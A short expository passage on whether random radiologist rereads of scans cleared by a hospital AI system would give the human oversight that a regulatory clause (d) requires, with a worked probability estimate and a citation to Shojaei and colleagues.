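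The hospital could have a radiologist reread a sample of the cleared scans. If 5 of 1,000 cleared patients had cancer and the radiologist reread 50 of the scans at random, the sample would have about a 23% chance of including any of the five. Rereading might reveal over time that the system was getting worse, but it would come too late for some patients with cancer and miss most of the others. It isn't clear whether this would satisfy clause (d), which requires that overseers be able to decide to disregard an output "in any particular situation". Shojaei and colleagues found that guidance on human oversight of such systems was still limited.
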